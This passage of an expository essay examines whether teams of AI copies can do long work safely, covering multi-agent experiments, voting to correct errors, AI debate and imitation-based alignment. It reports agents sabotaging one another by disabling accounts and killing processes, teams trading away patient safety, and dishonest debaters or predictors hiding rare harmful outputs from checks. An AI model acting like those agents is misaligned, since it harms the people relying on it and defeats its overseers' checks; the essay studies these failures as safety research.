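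Finally, Shah noted that governments and the public impose rules on large organisations that small teams can ignore, and an AI system presumably wouldn't have this burden. Another commenter suggested that safety requirements, such as making every step of the work transparent, might have a similar effect. Shah mostly disagreed, because he expected developers to design those requirements with much more care.

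Each of them also imagined a group of copies of himself. Shah thought his copies would do far better than he could alone, if they had time to learn a protocol and adapt it. Wentworth thought a small team of his copies would too, but he expected them to avoid bureaucracy and work in small groups, with forums and prizes for solving problems. He distrusted this picture because he suspected that most people believe copies of themselves would run things well, and that most of them are wrong.

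### When everyone knows the goal but nobody checks

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams that had no conflicts of interest. Each team had one manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model. The manager split the task into eight parts, and the coders could not message one another. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500.

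The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but it couldn't do both. The test group of 100 patients included 28 with sepsis, so to reach 95% the program had to treat at least 27 people, which already brings the average cost to $1,445. The agents knew about both goals and had to choose how to balance them.

On the more capable models, teams chose a much less safe balance than single agents. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but about five with Opus 4.1 and one with Sonnet 4.6.

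The researchers suspected diffusion of responsibility, in which each member leaves a problem for someone else. They had a language model read the records of each run and note whether any agent tested the finished program on real data, noticed that it was missing patients, and tried to fix it. They calculated how much of each arrangement's advantage over an ordinary team remained after accounting for these three behaviours. The table gives averages over five models, in percentage points of sepsis cases caught.

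| Arrangement | Advantage over an ordinary team | Advantage left after allowing for testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 | 4 |
| Team with a group chat | 13 | 3 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 | 6 |
| Team with a safety document | 15 | 14 |
| Team with both a lead and a document | 32 | 12 |

The three behaviours account for 84% of the single agent's advantage. They may not have caused it, because the researchers didn't choose which runs would include a test. Teams behaved much more like a single agent when they had a safety lead, a coder who was responsible for the whole program and could change any file. The safety document, which the manager wrote for everyone, hardly affected how often anyone tested the program, but it seems to have made the coders more cautious within their own parts.

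Putting a goal in the instructions did not ensure that any agent took care of it. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety didn't reliably help, and neither did having agents review one another's work, even when the researchers told the reviewers to look for safety problems in the whole system.

In a second task, agents built a news recommender and had to trade off views against misinformation. Diffusion of responsibility explained less of the single agent's advantage here. Testing, noticing and fixing accounted for only 16% of it, and that share could be due to chance. Combining a lead with a document was again the most reliable remedy. In a third task, writing consulting proposals, teams running on Opus 4.1 scored lower on ethics than a single agent, but adding an independent ethics lead raised their score above the single agent's. This initial gap was smaller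 for several other models.

These scores show that dividing up a task can change what a group aims for, even when every member is the same model. They don't show that teams reason less well, because a team that missed more sepsis cases also saved more money. A safety lead is also easier to provide here than in a tree of one-day workers. One agent can understand and test all of a small program, but understanding a large project might take much longer than a day.

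### Groups with and without a boss

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a task that comes closer to a long project. Groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game that people could play online. Some groups formed their own teams, some were given set roles, and others had a chief executive agent that assigned the work. How the groups were organized made little difference, and all the games were bad. They ran too fast for people, had baffling controls, and were very hard to learn.

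The choice of model mattered more to how the agents worked together. In the groups of 80, agents running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code but combined few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided conflicts because each one worked almost entirely on its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents regularly changed one another's files and still combined most of their work.

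Self-organised groups can do well when the parts of a task depend less on one another. Anthropic gave 45 Mythos Preview agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 software projects. The agents built their own tools, specialised, and found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Agents working separately on assigned sections found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens. But about half of the flaws the group found were outside the sections assigned to the separate agents. Within those sections, both approaches used a similar number of tokens per flaw.

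A central plan can also be worse than letting workers respond to what others have done. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026) compared two ways of organizing a team of agents. In one, a coordinator assigned all the roles at the start. In the other, agents took turns, and each read all of its predecessors' finished work before choosing a role or deciding not to take part. When each team was 16 copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language-model judge scored the coordinator's teams 0.767 out of 1 and the turn-taking teams 0.875. In a smaller trial with another model, turn-taking scored 44% higher than letting all the agents choose their roles at once.

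The turn-taking groups had no boss, but each member could adjust the plan after seeing finished work, which the coordinator could not do. A tree could do the same if its members had time to read the earlier work, but on a long project, short-lived members would soon run out of time.

Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*, tested the effect of letting a manager send work back. Two kinds of team, with the same members, tools and models, each wrote a report on the same 43 laptops. In one kind the manager could only comment, while in the other it could order up to two revisions. The reports written without forced revisions scored slightly higher for usefulness, 4.72 out of 5 compared with 4.62. The teams whose managers could order revisions used 51.5% more tokens, and their reports contained 53% more hedging words such as "may" and "could". Before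 any revision, their drafts were no different from the other teams' reports.

Agachan and colleagues conclude that authority improves work only when the manager can check that work. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because both kinds of team did equally well on the technical details that a manager could have verified. But their conclusion would explain why the safety lead in the sepsis task was so useful, since that agent could run the program and count the patients the program missed.

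### How far copies behave as one agent

Copies of a model often make the same choice without communicating. When 30 agents started work on the fantasy game at the same time, 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents could build anything impressive they liked, and over half chose one of two kinds of program. These agents also ran into similar failures, although they could have warned one another. A worker in HCH who asks ten copies for ideas may get the same idea ten times unless she words the questions differently.

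A single agent in charge of all the work would often divide it up, but copies that think alike may fail to do so. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) put copies of Claude Haiku 5.5 in groups of nine. Each copy had one job and a choice of two servers, one able to handle six jobs and the other two. All the copies saw a record showing that the larger server had just started working again. In each of 24 groups that also knew the larger server would stay available, all nine copies chose it, so three jobs failed and the smaller server went unused.

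Each copy was trying to complete only its own job, but any one of them would still have done better on the idle server. The researchers then gave each member of a group a different number, without saying how to use it. With these numbers, copies of two other models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, spread out more and completed more jobs. A tree might therefore need to make its members less alike before they can divide work well.

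Copies also often fail to pool what they know. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two candidates for a job. Facts known to all four agents favoured the worse option, while facts known to only one agent favoured the better one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups running on other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent given all the facts was nearly always right.

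Copies of a model also have different goals once they have different instructions. Anthropic asked three copies to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. They soon treated each other as saboteurs, disabled each other's accounts and wrote scripts to shut down each other's work. Mythos 5 agents agreed on a truce in 98% of runs, but most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

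Dai's argument that copies have the same interests therefore depends on what each copy knows about the purpose of its task. In weak HCH, members with conflicting subtasks can only return conflicting answers, which the person above them can sort out. If members can change a shared memory, as in the version of strong HCH that Zhu describes, they can also undo one another's work before anyone above them notices.

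## Whether small errors can be corrected faster than they accumulate

Members who share a goal and respect one another's work still make mistakes. If a task has s steps, each depending on the one before, and each step succeeds with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability pˢ. When p is 99%, a 10-step task succeeds about 90% of the time, a 100-step task about 37% of the time, and a 1,000-step task about once in 23,000 attempts. In Ought's relay, one wrong line of code spoiled the work of 41 programmers, and a large tree would have far more steps than the relay did.

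The formula assumes that every mistake is fatal and that nobody corrects any, but neither has to be true. When Hugh advised his client to repair her car, his two totals were £1,800 apart, so a copy who got the insurance wrong by £200 would not have changed the advice. But a derivation or a computer program can fail because of one wrong symbol.

An early test by EleutherAI, a research group, shows both the benefit of splitting up a problem and the harm mistakes can do. GPT-3 had to work out nested sums such as (9 × 2 + 7) × 1 − 1. With one level of nesting, it was right 15% of the time when it answered directly and 66% when it wrote out each stage. With three levels, the figures were 2% and 17%.

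If each extra level had only repeated the same risk of error, step-by-step accuracy would have fallen from 66% to 44% and then 29%. It actually fell to 39% and then 17%, so the individual steps must have become harder too. By the third level, 46% of the answers were malformed, often because of unbalanced brackets.

EleutherAI then had GPT-3 use separate calls to split up functions defined in terms of other functions and combine the results. Accuracy fell from 22% at the first level to 0.9% at the third. Faulty prompts may partly explain the low scores, since a worked example that EleutherAI published gives f(5) as 5 but then uses the correct value, 44, in the calculation. On multiple-choice word problems, where GPT-3 first had to work out which calculations to do, it scored close to the 20% expected from guessing even when it wrote out the steps.

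### Copies that check one another

In 2016, Christiano proposed having copies check one another, which he called reliability amplification. Three copies discuss a question and each proposes an answer. They vote for every proposal they approve of, and the group picks at random among those with the most votes. He was concerned with copies that very occasionally behave badly, but the reasoning also applies to honest mistakes.

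If each copy is bad 1% of the time, at least two of the three are bad only about 0.03% of the time. Exactly one is bad about 3% of the time, and the result depends on whether the two good copies can recognise each other's answers as good. If they do no better than chance, the group picks the bad answer in a third of these cases, and the failure rate is back at 1%.

Amplification can raise the error rate, while voting can lower it. Suppose each round of training makes a person depend on ten helpers, any of whom can ruin the answer, and three such groups then take a majority vote that adds no errors of its own. If each helper fails 1% of the time, a group fails 9.6% of the time. The vote reduces this to 2.6%, still above the original 1%. If each helper fails 0.1% of the time, a group fails 1% of the time and the vote reduces this to 0.03%. In this example, the error rate falls from round to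 round only if it starts below about one in 300.

Christiano pointed out that errors are easier to correct in ordinary computers, because a calculation has one right answer and all the working machines agree on it. Suppose instead that a question has 99 good answers and one bad one, and each copy picks at random. If the copies can't tell which answers are good, no vote will bring the failure rate below 1%. On long projects, each copy may have its own plan in mind, and once the group has chosen one copy's first move, the others can't take over unless they understand the plan behind it. Copies that spend time arguing also have less time to think about the question.

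### A million moves without a mistake

Voting works best when each step is tiny and has only one right answer. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tested this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks this takes 2²⁰ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575. Before this, leading models that wrote out the whole solution in one go failed beyond five or six disks.

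The MAKER system uses a new worker for every move. The worker receives the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the positions of the disks. It returns one move and the new positions, which go to the next worker. Several copies answer each step independently, and MAKER keeps collecting answers until one leads every other by k votes.

To find how often this works, suppose each vote is right with probability p, and all the wrong votes agree on the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead. If every vote in it had gone the other way, the wrong answer would have finished k ahead. The original sequence has k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as its mirror image. The same is true of every such pair, so these are the odds that the right answer wins. The probability of getting a step right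 is therefore 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ), and the probability of getting all s steps right is

(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)⁻ˢ.

The table applies this formula to the 20-disk puzzle.

| Chance that one vote is right | Lead of 2 | Lead of 3 | Lead of 4 | Lead of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 98% |
| 99% | under 0.1% | 34% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 99.9% | 35% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

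When single votes are right 99% of the time, increasing the required lead from three votes to four takes about a third more votes and raises the chance of finishing the puzzle from 34% to 99%. Each extra vote in the required lead makes a mistake at any one step about 99 times rarer. The lead therefore needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps, s, and the total number of votes grows in proportion to s·ln(s). A task with a trillion steps would need a lead of only seven votes for a 99% chance of success.

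These savings depend on voting after every step. If each worker made 1,000 moves before a vote, two workers would rarely produce the same correct list, and the cost would be more than 10,000 times higher.

For the full run, Meyerson and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 mini, a small, cheap model that got roughly one move in a thousand wrong. With a required lead of three votes, MAKER made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

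MAKER also discarded any answer that was in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens, because these were signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time. Before discarding, the first two votes on a step were both wrong more often than if their errors had been independent. Discarding suspicious answers made this less common. Step 10,241 still took 18 votes. Some copies misread the list of disks on one peg, mistaking the bottom disk for the top one, and chose the same illegal move.

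The run refutes the claim that a long chain of fallible workers is bound to fail. But as Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge, it tests only execution, because every prompt contained the strategy and the workers didn't have to devise it. If the previous move didn't involve the smallest disk, the worker moves that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, the worker makes the only legal move that doesn't involve it. A worker can follow this rule without knowing why it works or how much of the puzzle is left, much like the members who each carry out one step of a Turing machine.

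### Letting the group choose the steps

In a smaller experiment, Meyerson and colleagues let the model choose the steps. Some copies of GPT-4.1 mini proposed ways to split a multiplication into two simpler problems, and others voted on the proposals. The group then solved the parts and voted on how to combine them. With enough voting, it correctly multiplied every pair of five-digit numbers it was given and 95% of the six-digit pairs. This is some evidence that voting can help a group choose how to divide a task, but schoolbooks already teach ways to divide a multiplication, so the group may not have had to find a new one.

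Another approach is to search automatically for a good division of labour. In *EvoMAS* (2026), a model reads records of a team's failures and redesigns the team. It replaced a majority vote among six identical workers with two solvers, set to different levels of randomness, and a separate verifier. For tasks whose steps must be done in order, it added a worker to divide up the task.

Counting identical answers doesn't work for open-ended writing, because many different answers can be good. In *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, Watts and Sokol have copies of a language model vote on whether a text is acceptable, and generate new texts until enough copies approve one. This works provided the copies can recognise a bad text.

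Smaller steps don't always help on practical tasks. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) compared five ways of dividing the work of applying value added tax. A single agent produced 49 wrong results, and in 30 of these the first mistake was about which country's rules applied. The most finely divided team produced 46, and in 39 of these the first mistake came at the last step, when an agent with a very narrow task had to reconcile the others' answers. Two intermediate arrangements did best, with 34 wrong results each.

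### Mistakes that every copy makes

Voting makes things worse when copies are usually wrong. If each copy has a 40% chance of getting a step right, requiring a three-vote lead reduces the group's chance to 23%, and requiring a ten-vote lead reduces it to 2%. A commenter raised this problem with Christiano's scheme, which assumes that copies rarely fail on any given question. Christiano treated questions that reliably cause failures as a separate problem, which he called security amplification.

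*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) found moves that a model gets wrong more than half the time in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of n pieces have to swap places by sliding and jumping. It takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, so even large versions are thousands of times shorter than the 20-disk Hanoi puzzle. As in MAKER, the model received the strategy and made one move per call, and a move needed a lead of three votes to be accepted. GPT-5.2 never finished the puzzle with 15 pieces on each side, but it finished the longer 16-piece version 96% of the time. The 15-piece version contained a few of the moves that the model usually got wrong, and one is enough to stop the whole chain.

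Pushkin and Abbé give workers more context when they disagree. If all the copies choose the same move, the system accepts it. Otherwise, the copies plan eight moves ahead from both the current position and the previous one, then use these plans to vote on the next move. With this method, GPT-5.2 solved the 15-piece puzzle every time. It often got a hard move right partway through a plan, even though it failed when the same move came first. But the method can't correct a mistake that all the copies agree on, because it accepts unanimous choices without looking ahead.

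Different models also found different moves hard, so a mixed group could correct some of these errors. That would help a team of different language models more than a tree of imitators, whose members all copy the same person. If Hugh has never heard of the city's charge for diesel cars, his imitators will all leave it out, and a vote among them won't correct the error.

Shared failures also occur outside puzzles. In *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026), 30 workers attempted 55 programming tasks. At least half the workers failed on 23 of the tasks (42%), so a majority vote would have been wrong or tied on those tasks. All 30 workers failed on at least one task.

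### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

A group can also go wrong when it has good reason to trust every step. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) analyses teams using the mathematics of error-correcting codes, which protect messages sent over noisy channels, and finds that MAKER has the kind of structure that is favourable under this theory. But the theory doesn't cover general debate between models, which can be persuasive or confidently wrong.

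In AI debate, two AI systems argue over an answer and a person judges between them. As in Ought's later experiments with album reviews, the debaters follow one branch of the argument until they reach a claim the judge can assess. They can't check every branch because, as *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains, a version of the argument that a person could follow may be far too long to write out, even when an AI's own calculation is short. So the scheme depends on the honest debater knowing which branch contains the flaw.

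Elizabeth Barnes and Christiano tested debate with people arguing over physics questions. In *Debate update* (2020), they report that a dishonest debater can often build an argument that both sides know is wrong but in which neither can find the mistake. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Quick tests prove that RSA-2048, a 617-digit number, is a product of smaller numbers, but nobody has published its factors. A dishonest debater can deny that it has any by dividing the possible factors into a million ranges and claiming that each range contains none. If RSA-2048 has two prime factors, the smaller one lies in one of these ranges, and the claims about all the others can be true. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false but can't say which. A judge who examines a range at random will almost certainly find nothing wrong.

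Barnes and Christiano thought a judge could learn to distrust this particular trick, but they could build similar arguments for all the physics questions they studied. A construction from logic shows how general the trick is. To defend a false claim F, a debater picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false. She then claims that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of these claims is false, but nobody can tell which without knowing whether A is true. She defends each claim in the same way, with a new uncertain statement. After ten rounds she has 1,024 claims, only one of which is false.

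If a thousand copies vote on one of these claims, they will probably accept it, and they will probably be right. An honest argument with 1,024 true claims looks much the same to a judge, because the other side can insist there must be a flaw somewhere. In the honest physics arguments, judges often needed to be at least 99% sure of a single claim to reach the right verdict, which Barnes and Christiano thought was too much to ask.

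Trees of imitators have the same weakness, because a member can split a question into subquestions that the model doesn't know how to answer. According to Barnes, such a tree can be indistinguishable from a good one unless somebody unpacks all of it, which distillation is supposed to make unnecessary. The member who chose the split may be honest, since a subquestion can seem relevant even if nobody can answer it.

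Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument only if it is small enough for random checks to find a flaw, or robust enough that it fails only when many of its steps are wrong. They believed that many important decisions have no such argument behind them.

### Rewarding doubt

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposed a form of debate in which the honest side doesn't have to find the flaw. A prover splits her claim into subclaims, and an estimator gives the probability that each one is true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. If she is right, she gains in proportion to how far off the estimate was, and if she is wrong, she loses by the same measure. They repeat the process with that subclaim until a person judges the last one.

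Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks one at random and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten, so on average she gains nothing. She can expect to gain only if she knows something the estimator has missed, and an obfuscated argument doesn't give her that knowledge.

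But an estimator can attack an honest argument in the same way. If a conclusion depends on ten subclaims all being true, a 10% doubt about each may be enough to reject it. The protocol therefore requires honest arguments to be ρ-stable, meaning that if each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, about a quarter of those positive studies would have to be wrong to change the majority, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion depends on 100 subclaims all being true, ρ is 100.

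With this requirement, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can win, and that an estimator can stop a dishonest one from gaining much on average. A July 2026 version corrects the original theorem's definition of stability. The proof also assumes that the honest prover can answer every subquestion in her own argument, and that the person's final judgement is correct. The estimator needs more computing power than the prover, and the amount it needs grows exponentially with the number of subclaims at each level, so each level can have only a few. If an honest argument is unstable, the protocol rejects it, which is safe but may leave people without a correct answer.

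Barnes admired the mathematics but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of the problem, because the protocol doesn't solve the examples she and Christiano had given. The protocol's defenders have shown that stable arguments exist whenever enough independent evidence supports the basic claims. But that condition is close to the one voting needs. In practice, someone has to know that the pieces of evidence are independent, and it is unclear how often a human judge could tell.

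*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) simplified the protocol. The opponent can either win by showing that the prover's argument depends too heavily on a few subclaims, or choose a subclaim to examine next. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 papers support it, and the prover says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 papers don't support it, so checking ten of them at random will expose at least one about 96% of the time. If the prover says that only 50 papers support the claim, one bad paper is enough to make the claim false, and ten checks would find a single bad paper only 20% of the time. The opponent can then object that the argument is too sensitive to a single error.

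In this version, honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does, and the guarantee applies to every individual question. The chance of finding a flaw in one debate is at least 1 in ρᵈ, where d is the number of levels. With a ρ of 4 and five levels, the chance is at least 1 in 1,024, so a few thousand debates would probably expose the flaw. By comparison, a full five-level tree with 99 subclaims at each split would have 9.5 billion claims at the bottom.

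Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can use human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers. A stable argument can therefore take little work to check, but an argument that depends on every step still takes a lot of work unless somebody knows more about how the steps fit together. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could supply machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims.

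Small errors are unlikely to change Hugh's advice about the car, because his totals were so far apart. Yudkowsky's one-day workers would often need a more fragile kind of argument, since one wrong line can invalidate the derivation of a new training method. They could at least test the finished method by training a network with it. A failed test would show that something was wrong but might not help them find the mistake.

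## Is imitating a person exactly harder than outperforming one?

Yudkowsky's one-day workers could test whether a newly invented method works by training a network with it, but the test would not reveal whether the method also does something harmful. Yudkowsky calls this the X-and-only-X problem in the critique that MIRI published. His example is an AI that writes programs for solving a Rubik's Cube. Developers can run each program, check that it solves the cube and count its moves, so they can easily train the AI to write good ones. But a program might also switch the computer's memory on and off in a pattern that sends mobile phone signals, and it would still pass the test. Solving the cube is X, and to get only X, the developers would have to rule out sending signals and countless other side effects.

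Christiano described the danger slightly differently. In his account, training that rewards only X can produce a system that has aims of its own, Y, and acts to serve both.

An exact imitation of a decent person would avoid the problem. If Hugh would never hide a transmitter in a program, an exact copy of him wouldn't either. An inexact copy could lose some or all of this protection, depending on how it differs from him.

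### Four grades of imitation

| Grade of imitation | What it guarantees about a hidden transmitter |
|---|---|
| Exact | The copy adds one only if the person would |
| Slightly less able but otherwise the same | The copy is very unlikely to add one, if this is known to be the only difference |
| Indistinguishable to a human judge | No guarantee about anything the judge couldn't detect |
| Statistically close on average | No guarantee about rare answers, or about small changes chosen to do harm |

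Yudkowsky gives the example of a copy that behaves exactly like Christiano with an IQ five points lower. He would trust it nearly as much as an exact copy if he knew for certain that nothing else had changed. That is hard to know, because an IQ test would detect the lower IQ but not other changes, such as the addition of a transmitter.

He expects statistical closeness to give very little protection against an intelligent adversary. If someone changes 50 characters in a 10,000-character program, 99.5% of it stays the same, but those 50 characters may be enough to fetch harmful code from elsewhere.

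Christiano had described another problem with training an imitator to match a person as closely as possible in *Against mimicry*. In his example, a person stacks blocks in three seconds 95% of the time and knocks them over the other 5%. A robot can knock the blocks over just as she does, but it takes ten seconds to stack them. Stacking slowly never matches what the person does, while knocking the blocks over matches it 5% of the time, so this training teaches the robot to fail every time. The person would want it to stack the blocks slowly, even though she never does so herself. So when an imitator lacks one of the person's abilities, nobody can rely on it to do only what the person would do, and nobody would want it to.

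### An imitator needs its target's abilities

Yudkowsky argues that imitating a person exactly is generally harder than outperforming them. A program can beat Shusaku, a nineteenth-century master of Go, by finding better moves than his, but to fool a scholar of his games it has to match both his strength and his style. A person is far more intelligent than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pen and paper, because doing so in her head would require the calculator's abilities as well as her own. Yudkowsky concludes that an AI able to pass a demanding Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell it from a person, would probably be smarter than anyone on Earth.

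The first part of this argument is hard to dispute, because an exact imitator must be able to do whatever its target can do. But it doesn't follow that the imitator must be able to do more. A second Hugh with an identical brain would imitate the first without any extra ability. If training produced a model that worked much like Hugh's mind, it wouldn't have to be cleverer than Hugh either.

Yudkowsky argues that to find an exact imitation of a person, the system doing the learning must be able to consider systems equivalent to whole human brains. He can't see how it could do this without being superintelligent. Ordinary training has no aims, but he expects that anything that could reproduce human thought so precisely would itself be intelligent, and that nobody could assume it was harmless.

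This creates two difficulties for the proposal. Other projects could build dangerous AI before anyone could build a good enough imitator. Developers also couldn't use the scheme to make the learning system safe, because the scheme needs that system to start. They would have an untrusted superintelligence from the beginning.

The imitator must also stay intelligent and decent when placed in an enormous organisation and asked odd questions, such as what to do next in "situation #1". With repeated training, later models must also imitate whole groups. Yudkowsky thought that even imitating people with an IQ of 90 for one day would take an AI powerful enough to slip harmful things past its developers. He expected weaker imitators to be safe only because they couldn't do the work.

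### How many human answers would expose a dishonest predictor?

Christiano had once suggested training a million different predictors, hoping that at least one would have no goal except predicting people faithfully. Developers would look for questions on which the predictors disagreed, ask a real person those questions, and discard the predictors that did badly. Yudkowsky tried to work out how many human answers this would take.

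He imagined an organisation that sends a quadrillion messages. A dishonest predictor targets a billion of them and gives each a one-in-a-million chance of being deliberately harmful, so about a thousand harmful messages get through.

The probabilities of all possible messages must add up to one, so the predictor has to take this millionth from the messages a person might really send. It gives each of them 0.999999 times the probability that an honest predictor would. Every time a person supplies a real answer, the odds that the dishonest predictor is the better one shrink by that factor. After n answers, they have shrunk by

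(1 − 1/1,000,000)ⁿ ≈ e^(−n/1,000,000),

where e is about 2.718. A million answers reduce the odds by a factor of only e. To reach 1,000 to 1, n must be a million times the natural logarithm of 1,000, or about 6.9 million. If each answer takes a person one day, this is almost 19,000 years of work.

With a million dishonest predictors, some will also be lucky. Suppose each puts all its probability on its own guess at ten coin flips. About one in 1,024 will guess all ten correctly and look 1,024 times better than a predictor that gave both sides an even chance. Developers would need another factor of 1,000 to catch the lucky ones, which brings the total to about 14 million answers. Yudkowsky suspected that they might need this many for every bad predictor.

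The arithmetic assumes that people are answering the questions the predictor has tampered with, but random checks would nearly always miss these because the predictor tampers with only one message in a million. Developers therefore have to find where the predictors disagree, and Yudkowsky couldn't see how to do this without comparing complete tables of probabilities. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁸⁰ possible 20-word messages. A language model can calculate the probability of any one of them, which makes it easy to check a real answer, but finding the harmful message is much harder because nobody knows which one to look up.

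Christiano's best guess was that, under plausible assumptions, a fixed number of samples would be enough for each bad predictor. He called this a tricky but not frightening mathematical problem and gave no calculation. He would clearly be right about a predictor that was certain to give a harmful answer to one particular question, because a single human answer would expose it once a comparison had found the question. Yudkowsky's predictor is harder to catch because its dishonest answers are spread so thinly across questions.

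The test is much less useful when imitation is imperfect. Suppose an honest but clumsy predictor gives every real message 1% too little probability. After 1,000 answers, the odds against it are more than 20,000 to 1, while the dishonest predictor has lost only a tenth of a percent, so the developers would discard the honest one. Yudkowsky saw no obvious way to adapt the scheme to imperfect imitators. Christiano thought there probably was one, but by 2018 he had become pessimistic about using large collections of predictors at all.

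Voting among copies can correct honest mistakes, but it wouldn't help much here either, because copies of a dishonest model could all give the same harmful answer when they see the same rare cue.

### Christiano gives up exactness

Christiano agreed that perfect imitation would avoid the X-and-only-X problem but wasn't plausible, and he said his approach didn't rely on it. His imitators could "mess up all over the place", as long as they weren't searching for ways to achieve something harmful. For example, an imitator that forgets the diesel charge gives Hugh's client bad advice, but it doesn't do so to further a plan.

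He hoped to keep imitators this way by two methods. The first, which he called informed oversight, is to have a more capable system check each imitator's work, with some insight into how it thinks. For example, a second model could share the imitator's weights and learn to explain its decisions. The overseer could then ask why a program for solving cubes keeps switching the memory on and off. The second is to look for situations in which an imitator is especially likely to behave badly, or to understand its workings well enough to show that it won't.

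In informed oversight, the more capable overseer is supposed to be an amplified group of imitators. This works only if such groups become more capable than their members, so the objections about shared understanding and memory threaten the scheme's safety as well as its usefulness. Christiano thought both kinds of check were hard problems but saw no reason yet to be very pessimistic. He said that if someone convinced him either was impossible, he would largely accept that his approach was doomed.

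Christiano had already moved away from pure imitation in earlier posts. In *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, he grants that imitating someone is often harder to learn than achieving the same goal another way, and suggests that the person should adjust their behavior to make it easier to copy. In his example, a person and an AI play a video game while a program learns to tell them apart. Only the person can collect stars, so the program learns that anyone who collects a star is human. An AI trained to fool the program would waste its time chasing stars. Christiano suggests that the person stop collecting them and find a way of scoring well that the AI can copy. He didn't expect this to become radically harder as AI improved.

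Meeting halfway avoids the block-stacking problem because the person can demonstrate stacking the blocks slowly. But she has to know which of her abilities the AI lacks, and that could be much less obvious when the task is a day's work on a hard question than when it is collecting stars.

### Predicting people and imitating them

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Yudkowsky applied a similar argument to language models, which learn by predicting the next word of human writing. Suppose a web page gives the number 8,633 followed by its prime factors, 89 and 97. The writer only had to multiply 89 by 97, but a model that reads from left to right has to factorise 8,633 to predict what comes next. With large enough primes, factorising becomes impossible in practice, while multiplying is still easy. To predict the results in a scientific paper, a model would have to work out how the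 experiment went. It would also have to predict people's mistakes, which takes more skill than making them. Yudkowsky concluded that the training task is harder than being a human, and that models trained on it probably won't think as humans do.

In the discussion of *GPTs are predictors not imitators*, one commenter objected that such comparisons mean little without a standard of performance. Predicting the signals from one's own eyes is also unlimited in difficulty, the commenter argued, but people only have to do it well enough to get by. Yudkowsky replied that he was answering people who thought a model trained on human writing could never become more capable than the writers, and his argument refutes that view.

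This argument doesn't show how capable an imperfect predictor has to be. Another critic imagined a game of rock-paper-scissors in which a player sees the opponent's move in advance, but in code. The player has to break the code to play perfectly, but can win a third of the time while ignoring it.

An imitator also doesn't need to predict anybody's exact words. If Hugh answered the same question on a thousand days, he would give a range of answers, and a copy only has to give each answer as often as he would. A model writing its own page of factorised numbers could pick the primes first and multiply them, as the original writer did. Yudkowsky agrees that predicting a particular text is harder than producing a realistic one. His 2023 argument is therefore mainly about what training by prediction could lead to, and it adds little to the case that an imitator must outperform its target.

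In a further reply, one person asked whether a model is intelligent because prediction demands it, or because it has learned to repeat useful steps of human reasoning. If a model forecasts an event better when it writes out how a person would think about it, at least some of its ability comes from imitation. That would help Christiano's scheme, since people could follow those steps. The same person expected imitation to explain less of this ability as models approached perfect prediction, but thought AI would transform the world well before then.

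Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reject the idea that advanced imitators would endanger humanity. No human has ever gained total control over everyone else, so a model that did so would be a very poor imitation. Krueger's *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* suggests that a model trained on human decisions will learn to plan, because planning produced those decisions. Cohen and Hutter reply that people plan in a limited, slightly lazy way, so a model that planned by seizing every available resource would fit the record of human behaviour badly. And a plan a model works out while imitating someone has no effect unless something carries it out.

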